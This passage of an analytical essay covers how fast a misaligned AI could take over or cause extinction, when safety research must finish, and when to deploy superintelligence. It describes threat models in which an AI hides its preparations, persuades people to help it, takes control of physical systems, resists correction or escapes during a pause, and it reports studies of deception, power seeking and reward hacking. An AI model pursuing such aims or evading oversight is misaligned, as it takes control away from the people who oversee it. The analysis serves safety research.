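Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that adoption will be slow is less convincing when applied to takeover, because an AI would not need widespread adoption to take over. It might need access to only a few large companies, or one government. Slow adoption would make a sudden takeover harder by leaving more factories, power grids and weapons under human control, but it would not rule out a takeover by a system able to act on its own.

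Even gradual adoption of AI could cause a permanent loss of control. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that companies will hand decisions to AI to cut costs, and that competitors who would rather keep people in charge will have to follow. The same pressure is strong in war, where waiting for human approval can be fatal. No single decision would end human control, and each might look sensible at the time. Growiec and Prettner treat the resulting takeover as irreversible because AI would be improving much faster than people could.

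### Why extinction could take much longer than takeover

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, a research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether AI could kill everyone, setting aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a scenario that would disprove it.

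They examined three dangers:

- Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, because people are too numerous and too widely spread.
- Engineered pandemics were a plausible cause of extinction, but the AI would also have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.
- Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, since people could move as far as the poles. A deliberate effort to heat the planet much further could, if the AI hid it from international monitoring.

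Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about but not impossible. The team found that an AI would need four capabilities. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep operating without people. It would need the last capability because society would begin to collapse while some people were still alive, and the AI would then have to continue its efforts with no human workers to maintain its equipment.

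The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports RAND's finding that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could do considerable damage if it had access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. That damage might be enough to end human control, but the RAND team did not set out to measure this.

The first of RAND's four requirements is doubtful. Growiec and Prettner describe an AI that has nothing against people but diverts the energy and materials they need to some other purpose, so humanity dies out as a side effect. The requirement may hold for the three dangers RAND examined, where somebody has to pursue the survivors, but an AI that took over the whole economy could remove what every survivor needs to live.

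The nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that once people had permanently lost control, an AI could take any amount of time to cause extinction. The isolated communities that make extinction hard in RAND's scenarios would survive the initial disaster, but the existential catastrophe would already have happened for them, because they would have no outside help and no way to regain control.

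The two positions are more compatible than they first appear. RAND's fourth requirement gives even a hostile AI a reason to wait, because killing its workers before robots could replace them would also shut down the AI. On Denain and Rivière's figures for robot production, it would have to wait years. Yudkowsky's much faster timetable requires the AI to become independent of human infrastructure without building millions of ordinary robots in ordinary factories.

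Growiec and Prettner describe ways in which people could die long after a takeover that at first looked successful. An AI with an imperfect understanding of what people need might do no harm until a new technology lets it stop supplying something essential. Or it might produce something lethal only once it is rich enough to do so. In both cases the chance of survival is 100% until a certain date and zero afterwards, so people couldn't tell from the years of safety whether that date was coming.

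The danger could also build up gradually, as rapid growth damages the environment or people's minds. In one version of their model, the hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption, so steady exponential growth raises it by the same amount every year. Suppose it starts at zero and rises by 0.2 percentage points a year. The chance of surviving t years is then

M(t) = e^(−0.001t²).

That gives 90% after 10 years, 50% after 26, and 8% after 50. After a decade, most observers would reasonably conclude the arrangement was working, and by the time they changed their minds, the AI might resist correction.

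In a final scenario, the AI stops working after people have forgotten how to run the economy without it. This takeover is reversible because control returns to people, though they might not survive the change. Growiec and Prettner's assumption that every takeover is permanent is therefore slightly too strong, even within their own set of scenarios.

### How much warning people would have

Before people can correct a dangerous AI, they have to notice the harm and work out which system caused it. A developer could, for example, take nine days to realise that its own AI agents had attacked another company's computers.

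On the fast view, a delay of nine days could be more time than people would have, though it is very short compared with the years it takes to build factories. Better monitoring might reduce the delay to hours. But once the system responsible was identified, governments and companies would still have to agree on what to do, and perhaps shut down services that millions of people depended on.

People's chance of correcting course depends on the time between the first clear sign of trouble and the point when recovery becomes impossible. An AI that prepared secretly for five years might leave people less time to react than one that acted openly over six months. This makes RAND's third requirement, that the AI hide its actions for long enough, especially important. A large robot economy would be impossible to hide, but its owners might see it as a commercial success until the machines stopped obeying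 them.

### The four times compared

The table measures time from the arrival of AI that surpasses the best humans in most fields. The 5 to 10 years for biology is Amodei's estimate. The decade for worldwide affluence is Binder's and starts from full automation instead. Narayanan and Kapoor's "decades" refers to AI's transformative effects in general. The remaining entries are inferences from each view's premises, and those for extinction assume that the AI is misaligned.

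| Event | Fast view: thought replaces most experiments | Middle view: experiments and factories set the pace | Slow view: adoption sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive strategic advantage | Days to months | A few years, for an actor well ahead of its rivals | Decades, or never if rivals adopt AI at a similar rate |
| Recovery becomes impossible | At about the same time, perhaps before anyone notices | A few years, as machines replace essential human labour | Decades, if at all, through growing dependence on AI |
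| Extinction | Almost at once, if the AI no longer needs people | Years to decades, possibly long after the takeover | Decades or longer, if at all |
| Large benefits from aligned AI | Months to a few years, with trials and laws the main delay | 5 to 10 years for 50 to 100 years of biology; about a decade for worldwide affluence | Decades |

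## How a deadline limits what safety research can achieve

Safety research helps humanity survive superintelligence only if it finishes while people can still use the results. Let S be the chance that the world reaches deployment without an earlier catastrophe. If the transition risk would be r without further safety work and r′ with it, the work raises humanity's chance of survival by

S(1 − r′) − S(1 − r) = S(r − r′).

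The gain can't exceed S × r, because safety work can't reduce the risk below zero. In the earlier example, the transition risk starts at 20% and developers wait until 2040. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, S is 98.6%, so perfect safety work would add 19.7 percentage points. At 1% a year, the limit is 17.4 points. If the transition risk starts at 2%, all further alignment research combined can add no more than 2 points.

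Work finished after deployment adds nothing to this gain. The true deadline may come somewhat later if people can still correct a dangerous system after deploying it, for instance because it needs robots and factories that take years to build. But researchers would be working against a system that might obstruct them, and on the fast view they would have only days.

### How much extra effort helps

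Suppose, for illustration, that the time needed to solve alignment follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 years. The chance of solving it within t years is then 1 − e^(−t/10). Doubling the speed of work halves the mean, which makes the chance 1 − e^(−t/5).

| Years until deployment | Chance of finishing | Chance at double speed | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 45% | 19 |
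| 5 | 39% | 63% | 24 |
| 7 | 50% | 75% | 25 |
| 15 | 78% | 95% | 17 |
| 30 | 95% | 99.8% | 5 |

Doubling the speed of research helps most when the deadline is about seven years away, because with much less time the work usually fails even at double speed, and with much more it usually succeeds without the speedup. Nobody knows the real mean time needed to solve alignment. If it were 30 years, doubling the speed would help most with a deadline about 21 years away. The example also treats alignment as either solved or unsolved, whereas real research might reduce the risk in stages.

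These gains in the chance of finishing become gains in the chance of survival when multiplied by S and by the risk that a solution would remove. If a solution removed a transition risk of 20% and S were close to 1, doubling the speed under a five-year deadline would add nearly 5 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival.

Doubling the speed of research for fifteen years also takes five times as much extra work as doubling it for three. Adding one year's worth of work at the original speed within the same deadline would raise the chance of finishing by 7 percentage points if the deadline is three years away, but by only 2 if it is fifteen years away. So a researcher deciding how to spend the next year has more reason to prepare for early deadlines than the table suggests.

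The amount of safety research can grow quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, as it hired people and existing researchers changed projects. But this increase won't necessarily bring a solution proportionally faster.

### Why more people cannot always replace more years

Some research steps can't start until others are finished. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord compares deep research to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish the structure of one storey before they start the next. If the project in the table also needed four years of steps that nobody could speed up, it could not meet a three-year deadline at any level of funding. Under a five-year deadline, doubling the speed of the remaining work would add 9 points instead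 of 24, and the most favourable deadline would move to about eleven years.

Ord was less certain of this effect than of any other he discussed. He noted that examples from business involve delays of at most a couple of years. Alignment research might have longer chains of dependent steps, but he had no measurements of them.

Some research also has to wait for systems that do not exist yet. A dangerous tendency might be too rare to study in today's models and become common only in more capable ones. Other failures might appear only after an AI has worked alone for days, which would slow every round of experiments on them.

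Ord calls a related problem "nearsightedness". People can't see distant threats clearly, so early researchers may work on the wrong danger, or solve a problem that later tools would have made easy. In 2014 he thought specific research might be worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later. He also thought an hour spent recruiting people or choosing better priorities might be worth ten hours of ordinary work. He therefore recommended about a decade of building the field, then more direct research.

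Ord was relying on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. The decade he had in mind ended in 2024, and the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Recruiting a student who needs five years of training achieves little in that time, so Ord's reasoning now supports direct research much more strongly.

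### How much weight short deadlines deserve

Nobody knows the deadline, and planning for an average one can mislead. In the example above, doubling the speed would add 24 points with a nine-year deadline. Someone who considered three and fifteen years equally likely would expect it to add only 18, even though the average is still nine years. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that people should take this uncertainty seriously and spread their collective work across different possible dates.

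*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares safety work aimed at human-level AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at its arriving in 20 to 70 years. It assumes that people are so unsure how difficult the problem is that the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work, so going from 10 to 20 researcher-years helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Doubling the total then adds the same amount to the chance of success at every deadline, and the peak at seven years disappears. A fixed amount of extra work is still worth more when the deadline is short, because less other work will get done in time.

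His first model gives the value of work for early AI relative to work for later AI as

(p_early / p_later) × (n_early / n_later) × (W_later / W_early),

where p is the chance of each case, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and W is the total work people will have done by the deadline. Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from a few colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. So work for early AI was worth about three times as much, even though they thought early AI less than a quarter as likely.

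In Cotton-Barratt's second model, work done today attracts more work later. He replaced the last two terms with the ratio of past work on the two cases, which his colleagues put at 3. The result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work for later AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work for early AI. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models. He was rightly hesitant about the numbers, since the guesses for W_later / W_early alone ran from 1.4 to 30.

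"Early" in his paper meant before about 2035. If someone now considered the two periods equally likely and kept the other medians, the models would give 15 and 3, and both results would favour preparing for early AI. The other medians are probably out of date too, so these figures mainly show how sensitive the answer is to forecasts of AI progress.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives reasons to keep preparing for later dates. It compares worlds where AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The effective altruism community has historically grown by 10 to 25% a year, and eight more years at that pace would multiply its resources by two to six. Longer deadlines also leave time to start organisations and train researchers. But governments and other funders would have longer to act, and the risk would probably be lower, so there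 would be less of it for anyone to reduce.

Forethought roughly estimates that a future in which humanity avoids an AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50% more with automation in 2035 than in 2027, largely because a faster transition makes an extreme concentration of power more likely. A researcher would then need to cut takeover risk by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 case to do as much good as a one-point cut in the 2035 case. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately would manage this. It thinks funders should lean towards the 2035 case, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two.

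The adjustment depends on contestable political judgements, including how much worse the future would be if China had more influence over it. Someone who cares only about survival can leave it out and would then give short deadlines more weight than Forethought does. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* favours short deadlines, partly because there is more risk to remove in riskier worlds and partly because it is easier to plan for a world that has changed little. The commenter gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five.

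### Whether AI could finish what people start

Some alignment research might take people decades to make useful. One example is agent foundations, the theoretical study of how goal-directed systems reason and make decisions. If superintelligence is three years away, such work seems worthless.

Vladimir_Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that AIs may be able to finish long-horizon research that people can't complete before the deadline. Even a very incomplete theory could help people tell those AIs what to work on. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about which directions were promising.

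Human safety research would help mostly by giving AI research better direction, because it would save the AI little work. If AI did research 20 times as fast as people, four years of human work would save it about ten weeks. Ten weeks could matter a great deal if takeoff lasted only months. Otherwise, to help much, the human work would have to lead the AI to research it would not have done by itself.

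Charbel-Raphaël, a commenter on the post, thinks short deadlines still make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. Theory takes time away from monitoring existing systems and working on policy, and a flawed theory could mislead later AI researchers. He also suspects that theorists find the argument for long-horizon research attractive because it justifies what they already do, which may be true but doesn't make the argument wrong.

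Another commenter, Nikola Jurkovic, argues that AI companies probably won't assign their AIs to a research programme that their leaders don't respect, so its supporters should concentrate on making it credible. John Wentworth disagrees because outsiders can use publicly available models. Thane Ruthenis replies that companies may stop selling access to their best models, and that once progress accelerates, a 90-day lag could separate systems as different as GPT-2 and GPT-4. Ruthenis's concern looks stronger now that METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic depends heavily on unreleased models.

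Kabir Kumar objects that an AI able to complete decades of alignment theory might already be capable of pursuing its own goals, so people would need to align it before they could trust its help. The case for using AI to do this research is strongest if AI becomes good at research well before it becomes dangerous. At OpenAI, agents' estimated success on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. That is rapid improvement, but these tasks are much shorter than the years of work that alignment theories need.

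### A test of automated safety research

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI can already do a narrower kind of safety research. An earlier version had the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They asked AI agents to find training methods that would reduce ten known faults in small language models:

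| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | States something it internally treats as false when under pressure |
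| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given does not support |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. A separate AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying a stronger model. Each approved method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents then shared their scores and tried again.

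A method's score was the fraction of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. Raising a benchmark result from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, would close half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero. They also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

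For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly held up in Petri, a tool that simulates adversarial conversations. This is good evidence that the agents had changed the models' behaviour and not just their scores on particular tests.

The comparison with people is weaker. Twenty-eight safety researchers, who averaged two and a half years in the field, contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the people closed 20%.

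But the people never saw how their ideas performed, so they could not improve them. The automated result was also the best of about 150 attempts, compared with roughly four human ideas per failure. Even if every attempt on both sides were drawn independently from the same range of quality, the best of 150 would beat the best of four about 97% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. They take it as evidence that AI can search through far more methods than people can, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 they paid each researcher. That is an advantage for work under a deadline, even if the individual ideas are no better.

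The study also bears on Vladimir_Nesov's argument. Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that each started from one of the human ideas and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well, so the specific human suggestions gave no measurable help. But both groups had also read the same research literature, presumably written almost entirely by people. When they removed the literature review from a search for ways to reduce sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. This was a single run, but it suggests that earlier human research can help AI even when a particular researcher's advice does not.

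People may matter more when a problem needs a new idea. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a 12-week experiment in which AI agents produced 936 studies, many of them about language models. The agents' papers scored higher for rigour than recent human preprints, but only 20% introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. An alignment problem that needs a new concept could therefore remain slow to solve even after AI has made routine experiments easy to run.

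### Systems more capable than their overseers

Chen and colleagues mostly used a strong AI to improve much weaker ones. Aligning superintelligence would probably require using a weaker AI to improve a stronger one. They tried a mild version of this by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the trained model scored 65% on the Petri audit, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

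The gap in ability was only two points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about an eighth of what Anthropic's models have gained since early 2025. The early version had already received some alignment training. Chen and colleagues measured only the ten failures that the AI was trying to fix, and did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The experiment does not show whether the method would work across a large gap, or against a system trying to hide its faults.

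A larger problem is knowing what to measure. Researchers at Anthropic concluded from an earlier experiment on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones that the main bottleneck was shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes similar trouble at the research organisation Arcadia Impact. Each automated run produced a couple of hundred batches of dense, jargon-filled changes, and researchers who read them often got the wrong impression. The metrics also tended not to measure what the original question was about. If people have to check such work, the time they spend reading it is another delay that adding AI researchers can't shorten.

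*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why the checking may fail. It focuses on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding whether a collection of test results proves that a new AI is safe. AI trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people are least likely to notice, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

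Combining the evidence is difficult too. Suppose three tests would each miss a dangerous system 10% of the time. All three would miss it once in a thousand cases if their errors were independent, but once in ten if they shared the same blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to have more shared blind spots than human research, because the AI researchers would often be copies of the same model.

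In most sciences, researchers eventually correct such errors through further experiments, as physicists did with the nineteenth-century belief that light travelled through an invisible "aether". Alignment researchers may not get a second attempt, as Yudkowsky also warns.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* proposes using automated researchers to test and improve oversight methods, for example by finding better ways to detect AI that is secretly working against its developers. This seems a good use of them while people can still verify the results on weaker models. Bowkis and colleagues would still want a reason to think that methods proven on weaker models will work on stronger ones, and nobody yet has a reliable way to predict whether they will.

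An undetected error would also affect how developers used their remaining time. If automated research convinced them that the transition risk had fallen from 20% to 2% when it was still 20%, they might deploy early and abandon the work that could have revealed the mistake.

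## When to deploy if the aim is humanity's long-run survival

On the impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live, waiting for safer AI does almost no harm in itself. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) makes the best-known case for this, though it begins by estimating how many possible lives are lost to delay. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10^13 stars. If each star could support ten billion people, humanity would forgo more than ten trillion possible lives for every second it took to settle them. From this estimate alone, a utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, might conclude that we should develop technology as fast as we can.

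Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades, whereas in an existential catastrophe we would lose everything. He estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years, which is 1% of a billion-year future. At that rate, delaying superintelligence from 2026 to 2040 would lose as much expected value as adding 0.0000014 percentage points of existential risk.

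The exchange rate assumes that distant generations matter as much as ours. Bostrom thinks his conclusion would still hold with some discounting of the future, but the discount would have to be tiny. At 1% a year, an endless series of equally good years is worth only a hundred times the first one, so a one-year delay would lose as much expected value as an added percentage point of risk. Most utilitarians reject this kind of discounting.

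Without it, the main drawback of waiting is the background hazard, λ. The best date to deploy is then the one that maximizes humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the transition.

### Finding the best date

In 2021 Binder proposed a simple model for finding that date. It starts from the same survival formula as before, e^(−λT) × (1 − r), where T is the length of the wait, and adds an assumption about how the transition risk r falls. If r₀ is the risk of deploying today and α is the rate of safety progress, the proportional rate per year at which further safety work reduces the risk, then r = r₀e^(−αT). Humanity's chance of coming through is

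P(T) = e^(−λT) × (1 − r₀e^(−αT)).

Each further year of waiting lowers this chance by a proportion λ, because a catastrophe might happen first. The same year of safety work removes αr from the transition risk, which raises the chance of a safe transition by a proportion αr/(1 − r). Waiting helps for as long as the gain exceeds the loss. The two are equal when

αr/(1 − r) = λ, which gives r* = λ/(λ + α).

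This r* is the highest transition risk humanity should accept. The wait needed to reach it is T* = ln(r₀/r*)/α, or zero if the risk is already below r*.

The table uses an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, with the low, middle and high hazards from the earlier discussion of non-AI dangers. Deploying immediately would give an 80% chance of survival in every row.

| Background hazard per year | Best wait | Transition risk at deployment (r*) | Chance of survival |
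|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 53 years | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 30 years | 1% | 96.1% |
| 1% | 8 years | 9% | 84.0% |

In the first year, safety work cuts the transition risk from 20% to 18.1%, a much larger change than the 0.1% risk the hazard adds each year. After 30 years the transition risk is down to 1%, and another year of work would remove only about 0.1 percentage points, so further delay no longer improves humanity's chance of long-run survival.

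The deployment date doesn't have to be exact. With a hazard of 0.1%, deploying ten years early or ten years late lowers humanity's chance of survival by less than one percentage point. Deploying 20 years too early lowers it by over four points, and 20 years too late by about one. But someone who waited 30 years when the true hazard was 1% would leave humanity with a 73% chance of survival, which is worse than if they had deployed at once.

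The AI Futures Project's proposed date of 2040, a 14-year wait from 2026, gives survival chances of 94.9%, 93.7% and 82.6% in the three rows, each within five percentage points of the best possible. This somewhat supports the proposal despite the uncertainty, though the result depends on the assumed 10% rate of safety progress.

### Why never deploying loses in the end

If the risk of catastrophe never falls below some fixed level above zero, a catastrophe will eventually happen. For survival over the very long run, deploying an AI with any chance of success is therefore better than never deploying one, even if the AI has a 99% chance of killing everyone.

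By the same reasoning, waiting longer than −ln(1 − r₀)/λ is more dangerous than deploying today, even if the wait would make the AI perfectly safe. With an initial risk of 20%, this limit is about 2,230 years at the lowest hazard, 223 years at the middle one and 22 years at the highest.

Never deploying can be better than deploying immediately if the hazard falls, as it eventually does in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model. In the earlier example, where the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, never deploying gives an 87% chance of lasting survival, compared with 80% for immediate deployment. The best choice is to wait 32 years and then deploy, which gives 96%. The best wait depends little on whether the hazard rises or falls, because the hazard changes little over a few decades. If it doubled every century instead, the best wait would be 28 years.

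### Why a threatened government would deploy sooner

A government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. A war could destroy one country without destroying the rest of the world, so its leaders may use a hazard much higher than λ. A government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would accept a transition risk of 9% and deploy after eight years. If the yearly hazard to humanity were only 0.1%, deploying then would give humanity a 90% chance of survival instead of 96%. An individual who used the ordinary yearly chance of dying instead of λ might want to deploy even earlier.

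Binder worries that spreading safety techniques could therefore increase existential risk. For example, if a new technique cut the transition risk from 12% to 8%, a government that was waiting for the risk to fall to 9% would deploy at once, although humanity would do better to wait for 1%.

But in Binder's own model, that government would have deployed within three years anyway, at a risk of 9%. Publishing the technique therefore makes everyone safer unless something would otherwise have restrained the government in those three years, such as a treaty or an easing of the threat against it, in which case publishing can make things worse.

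### Nobody knows how fast safety improves

Researchers can't measure α, because they can't measure the transition risk. They can show that a training method makes a model lie less often, but not how much this reduces the chance of catastrophe. In the next table, the hazard stays at 0.1% a year and the initial risk at 20%.

| Safety progress per year (α) | Best wait | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
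| 0.4% or less | None | 80% |
| 0.5% | 36 years | 80.3% |
| 1% | 79 years | 84.0% |
| 5% | 46 years | 93.6% |
| 10% | 30 years | 96.1% |
| 20% | 18 years | 97.7% |

The best wait is longest when safety progress is slow but still fast enough to justify waiting. Faster progress makes AI safe enough to deploy sooner, while with very slow progress the hazard faced during the wait outweighs the gain in safety. With an initial risk of 20%, waiting helps only if α, the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, is more than four times λ, the hazard rate during the wait. If the hazard is 1% a year, safety work would have to reduce the risk by more than 4% a year.

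If α is close to zero, the formula favours immediate deployment even when the danger is enormous. This seems perverse, partly because the model treats α as fixed. People who delay superintelligence can also hire more safety researchers or try different methods. If research is making little progress, they should ask whether anything could speed it up before they decide to deploy.

The formula for r* also compares the advantages and disadvantages of waiting only a little longer. If research made no progress for 15 years and then produced a breakthrough, waiting one year would look worthless, but waiting 20 years could still be the best choice.

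McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) assumes a different pattern of progress. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have about a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He thought the risk might be 90% or more if nobody had done any alignment work, whereas Ord's 10% estimate already allowed for a great deal of future work. He also guessed that each year of research would reduce the risk by about one percentage point, so solving the problem would take about 50 years.

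He expected researchers to run out of easy problems, but he also expected their numbers to grow and their work to become more relevant as the design of advanced AI became clearer. He guessed that together these effects would make the transition risk fall in a roughly straight line. If so, the yearly benefit of waiting doesn't shrink, and at any hazard up to 1% a year humanity should wait until the transition risk is gone. At 1% a year, the 50-year wait gives a 61% chance of survival, compared with 50% for deploying at once. If the risk instead fell exponentially, starting at the same one point a year, the best wait at that hazard would be only 20 years. The best date therefore depends heavily on whether the current rate of progress lasts, as well as on the rate itself.

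### What else could arrive during the wait

McAleese separates dangers that build up steadily from those that arrive with new technologies. Using Ord's figures, he puts the steady risks from nature, nuclear war and environmental damage at about 0.003% a year. One year of alignment research would, on his guess, remove about 300 times as much risk. He concludes that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could wait 1,000 years without accumulating much risk. (It would accumulate about 3%.)

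New technologies are the stronger reason to hurry. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics, unforeseen dangers and other human-made risks come to about 8% this century, close to his 10% for AI. McAleese treats these as one-off risks that arise when somebody develops the technology. If aligned superintelligence came first, it might manage all of them, and humanity would face only one dangerous transition instead of having to survive each of the others before superintelligence arrived.

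This can change the best date to deploy. Suppose the steady hazard is 0.01% a year, with the same 20% initial risk and 10% safety progress as before. In 20 years, a new biotechnology will bring a one-off 5% chance of catastrophe unless aligned superintelligence already exists. Deploying just before the biotechnology arrives gives a 97.1% chance of survival, while waiting 53 years gives 94.4%. Waiting 53 years would still be better if the biotechnology's risk were below about 2.3%.

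McAleese doesn't think this justifies a rush, because hurrying leaves less time for alignment. He prefers differential technological development, Bostrom's term for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. If governments could delay the biotechnology as well, they would not have to choose between the two risks. This would take a great deal of international cooperation, which wars or severe climate change could make harder.

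He acknowledges that his estimates are very uncertain, but says that being right to within a factor of ten is good enough for comparing risks. That is true for the steady risks but not for new technologies. Their 8% risk, spread evenly over the century, is roughly 0.08% a year. If a year of alignment research removed only 0.1 percentage points of risk instead of one, waiting that year would remove barely more risk than it added.

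A delay could also make the transition itself more dangerous, even as alignment research advanced. If nobody built superintelligence but computer chips kept getting cheaper, more groups would be able to afford to build it. Small groups might have no safety staff and would be harder for inspectors to watch. In McAleese's worst case, anyone could build a superintelligence on a personal computer. He suggests that slowing hardware progress could avoid this, although chip makers have strong reasons to resist.

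On the other hand, he thinks genetic engineering might produce much more intelligent people over several decades. They would probably speed up both AI and alignment, but he suspects they would help alignment more, because it depends more on foresight and less on trial and error.

### Deployment in stages

Binder's model has a single date on which superintelligence starts to matter. Bostrom (2026) distinguishes reaching the capability from fully deploying it, and finds that it is often best to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deployment. His calculations are based on the interests of people now alive, but the distinction also matters on the impersonal view.

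Researchers might learn much more from a finished system than from weaker ones. If safety work reduced the transition risk by 2% a year before the system existed and by 20% a year afterwards, cutting that risk from 20% to 1% would take 150 years without the system and 15 with it. Delaying the system's construction would then be a poor use of time.

But the system would already be dangerous during the pause. Somebody might steal it, it might escape, or its owners might lose patience. A 1% chance of such a disaster each year would add to the background hazard and make the best pause much shorter than 15 years. Bostrom warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

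### If AI took over but built something worthwhile

So far the calculation has counted an AI takeover as a total loss. An asteroid that killed all complex life would leave nobody to build a future, but an AI that displaced humanity might build its own civilisation, whose members might have lives worth living. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an essay on the EA Forum, therefore argues that alignment work is not clearly valuable for total utilitarians, who count everyone's well-being equally. It points out that most humans are not utilitarians, and suggests that unaligned AIs could well be conscious and might learn moral concepts from the human writing used to train them. It makes an exception for alignment work that would make future beings more likely to be conscious.

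This objection can be added to the model. Let f be the value of the future after a takeover, as a fraction of its value with aligned AI. The expected value of waiting T years is then

e^(−λT) × [1 − r(1 − f)].

With a hazard of 0.1% and the usual values for r₀ and α, the best wait is 30 years if f is 0, 23 years if f is 0.5, and seven years if f is 0.9. Immediate deployment is best only if f is above about 0.95. The objection therefore shortens the best wait, but eliminates it only if AIs that seized power would create almost as much value as an aligned AI would.

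A critic in the comments on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* doubts that unaligned AIs would create as much value as humans. The critic expects nearly all the value in the future to come from people or AIs who deliberately try to create it, because this is so much more effective than producing it as a by-product of economic activity. Even two groups that both wanted to create good experiences might differ a hundredfold in how much value they got from the same computing power. The critic also thinks that, after long reflection, thoughtful humans would agree more with each other than with AIs. The writer answers that an AI that makes itself happy for selfish reasons adds just as much well-being as one that acts from altruism. This is correct on utilitarian grounds, but the critic replies that selfish AIs might have no reason to create large numbers of happy beings.

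Another commenter finds it strange for total utilitarians to prefer AIs whose values nobody knows to humans, some of whom they know to be total utilitarians. The commenter's toy model has a million possible value systems, of which humans and AIs each hold a random selection, except that the human selection is certain to include the commenter's own. If each selection contained a thousand systems with equal influence, the commenter's values would get 0.1% of the influence under humans and, on average, 0.0001% under AIs. The model probably exaggerates the difference, since AIs trained on human writing might end up closer to human values than a random selection would be. And 0.1% is still a small share, which supports the essay's claim that human control would not guarantee a good future by utilitarian standards.

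A takeover could also be worse than extinction. Sotala and Gloor (2017) discuss how superintelligence might cause suffering on an enormous scale, or prevent such suffering from other causes. If the average takeover were as bad as an aligned future would be good, f would be −1 and the best wait would rise from 30 to 37 years. The risk of a similarly bad outcome without superintelligence, such as a permanent and cruel dictatorship, would be a reason to deploy sooner.

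None of this affects someone whose aim is the survival of humanity in particular. They can set f to zero however happy the AIs might be, but they can't then defend their position by saying that all possible lives count equally.

### Futures that are neither good nor lost

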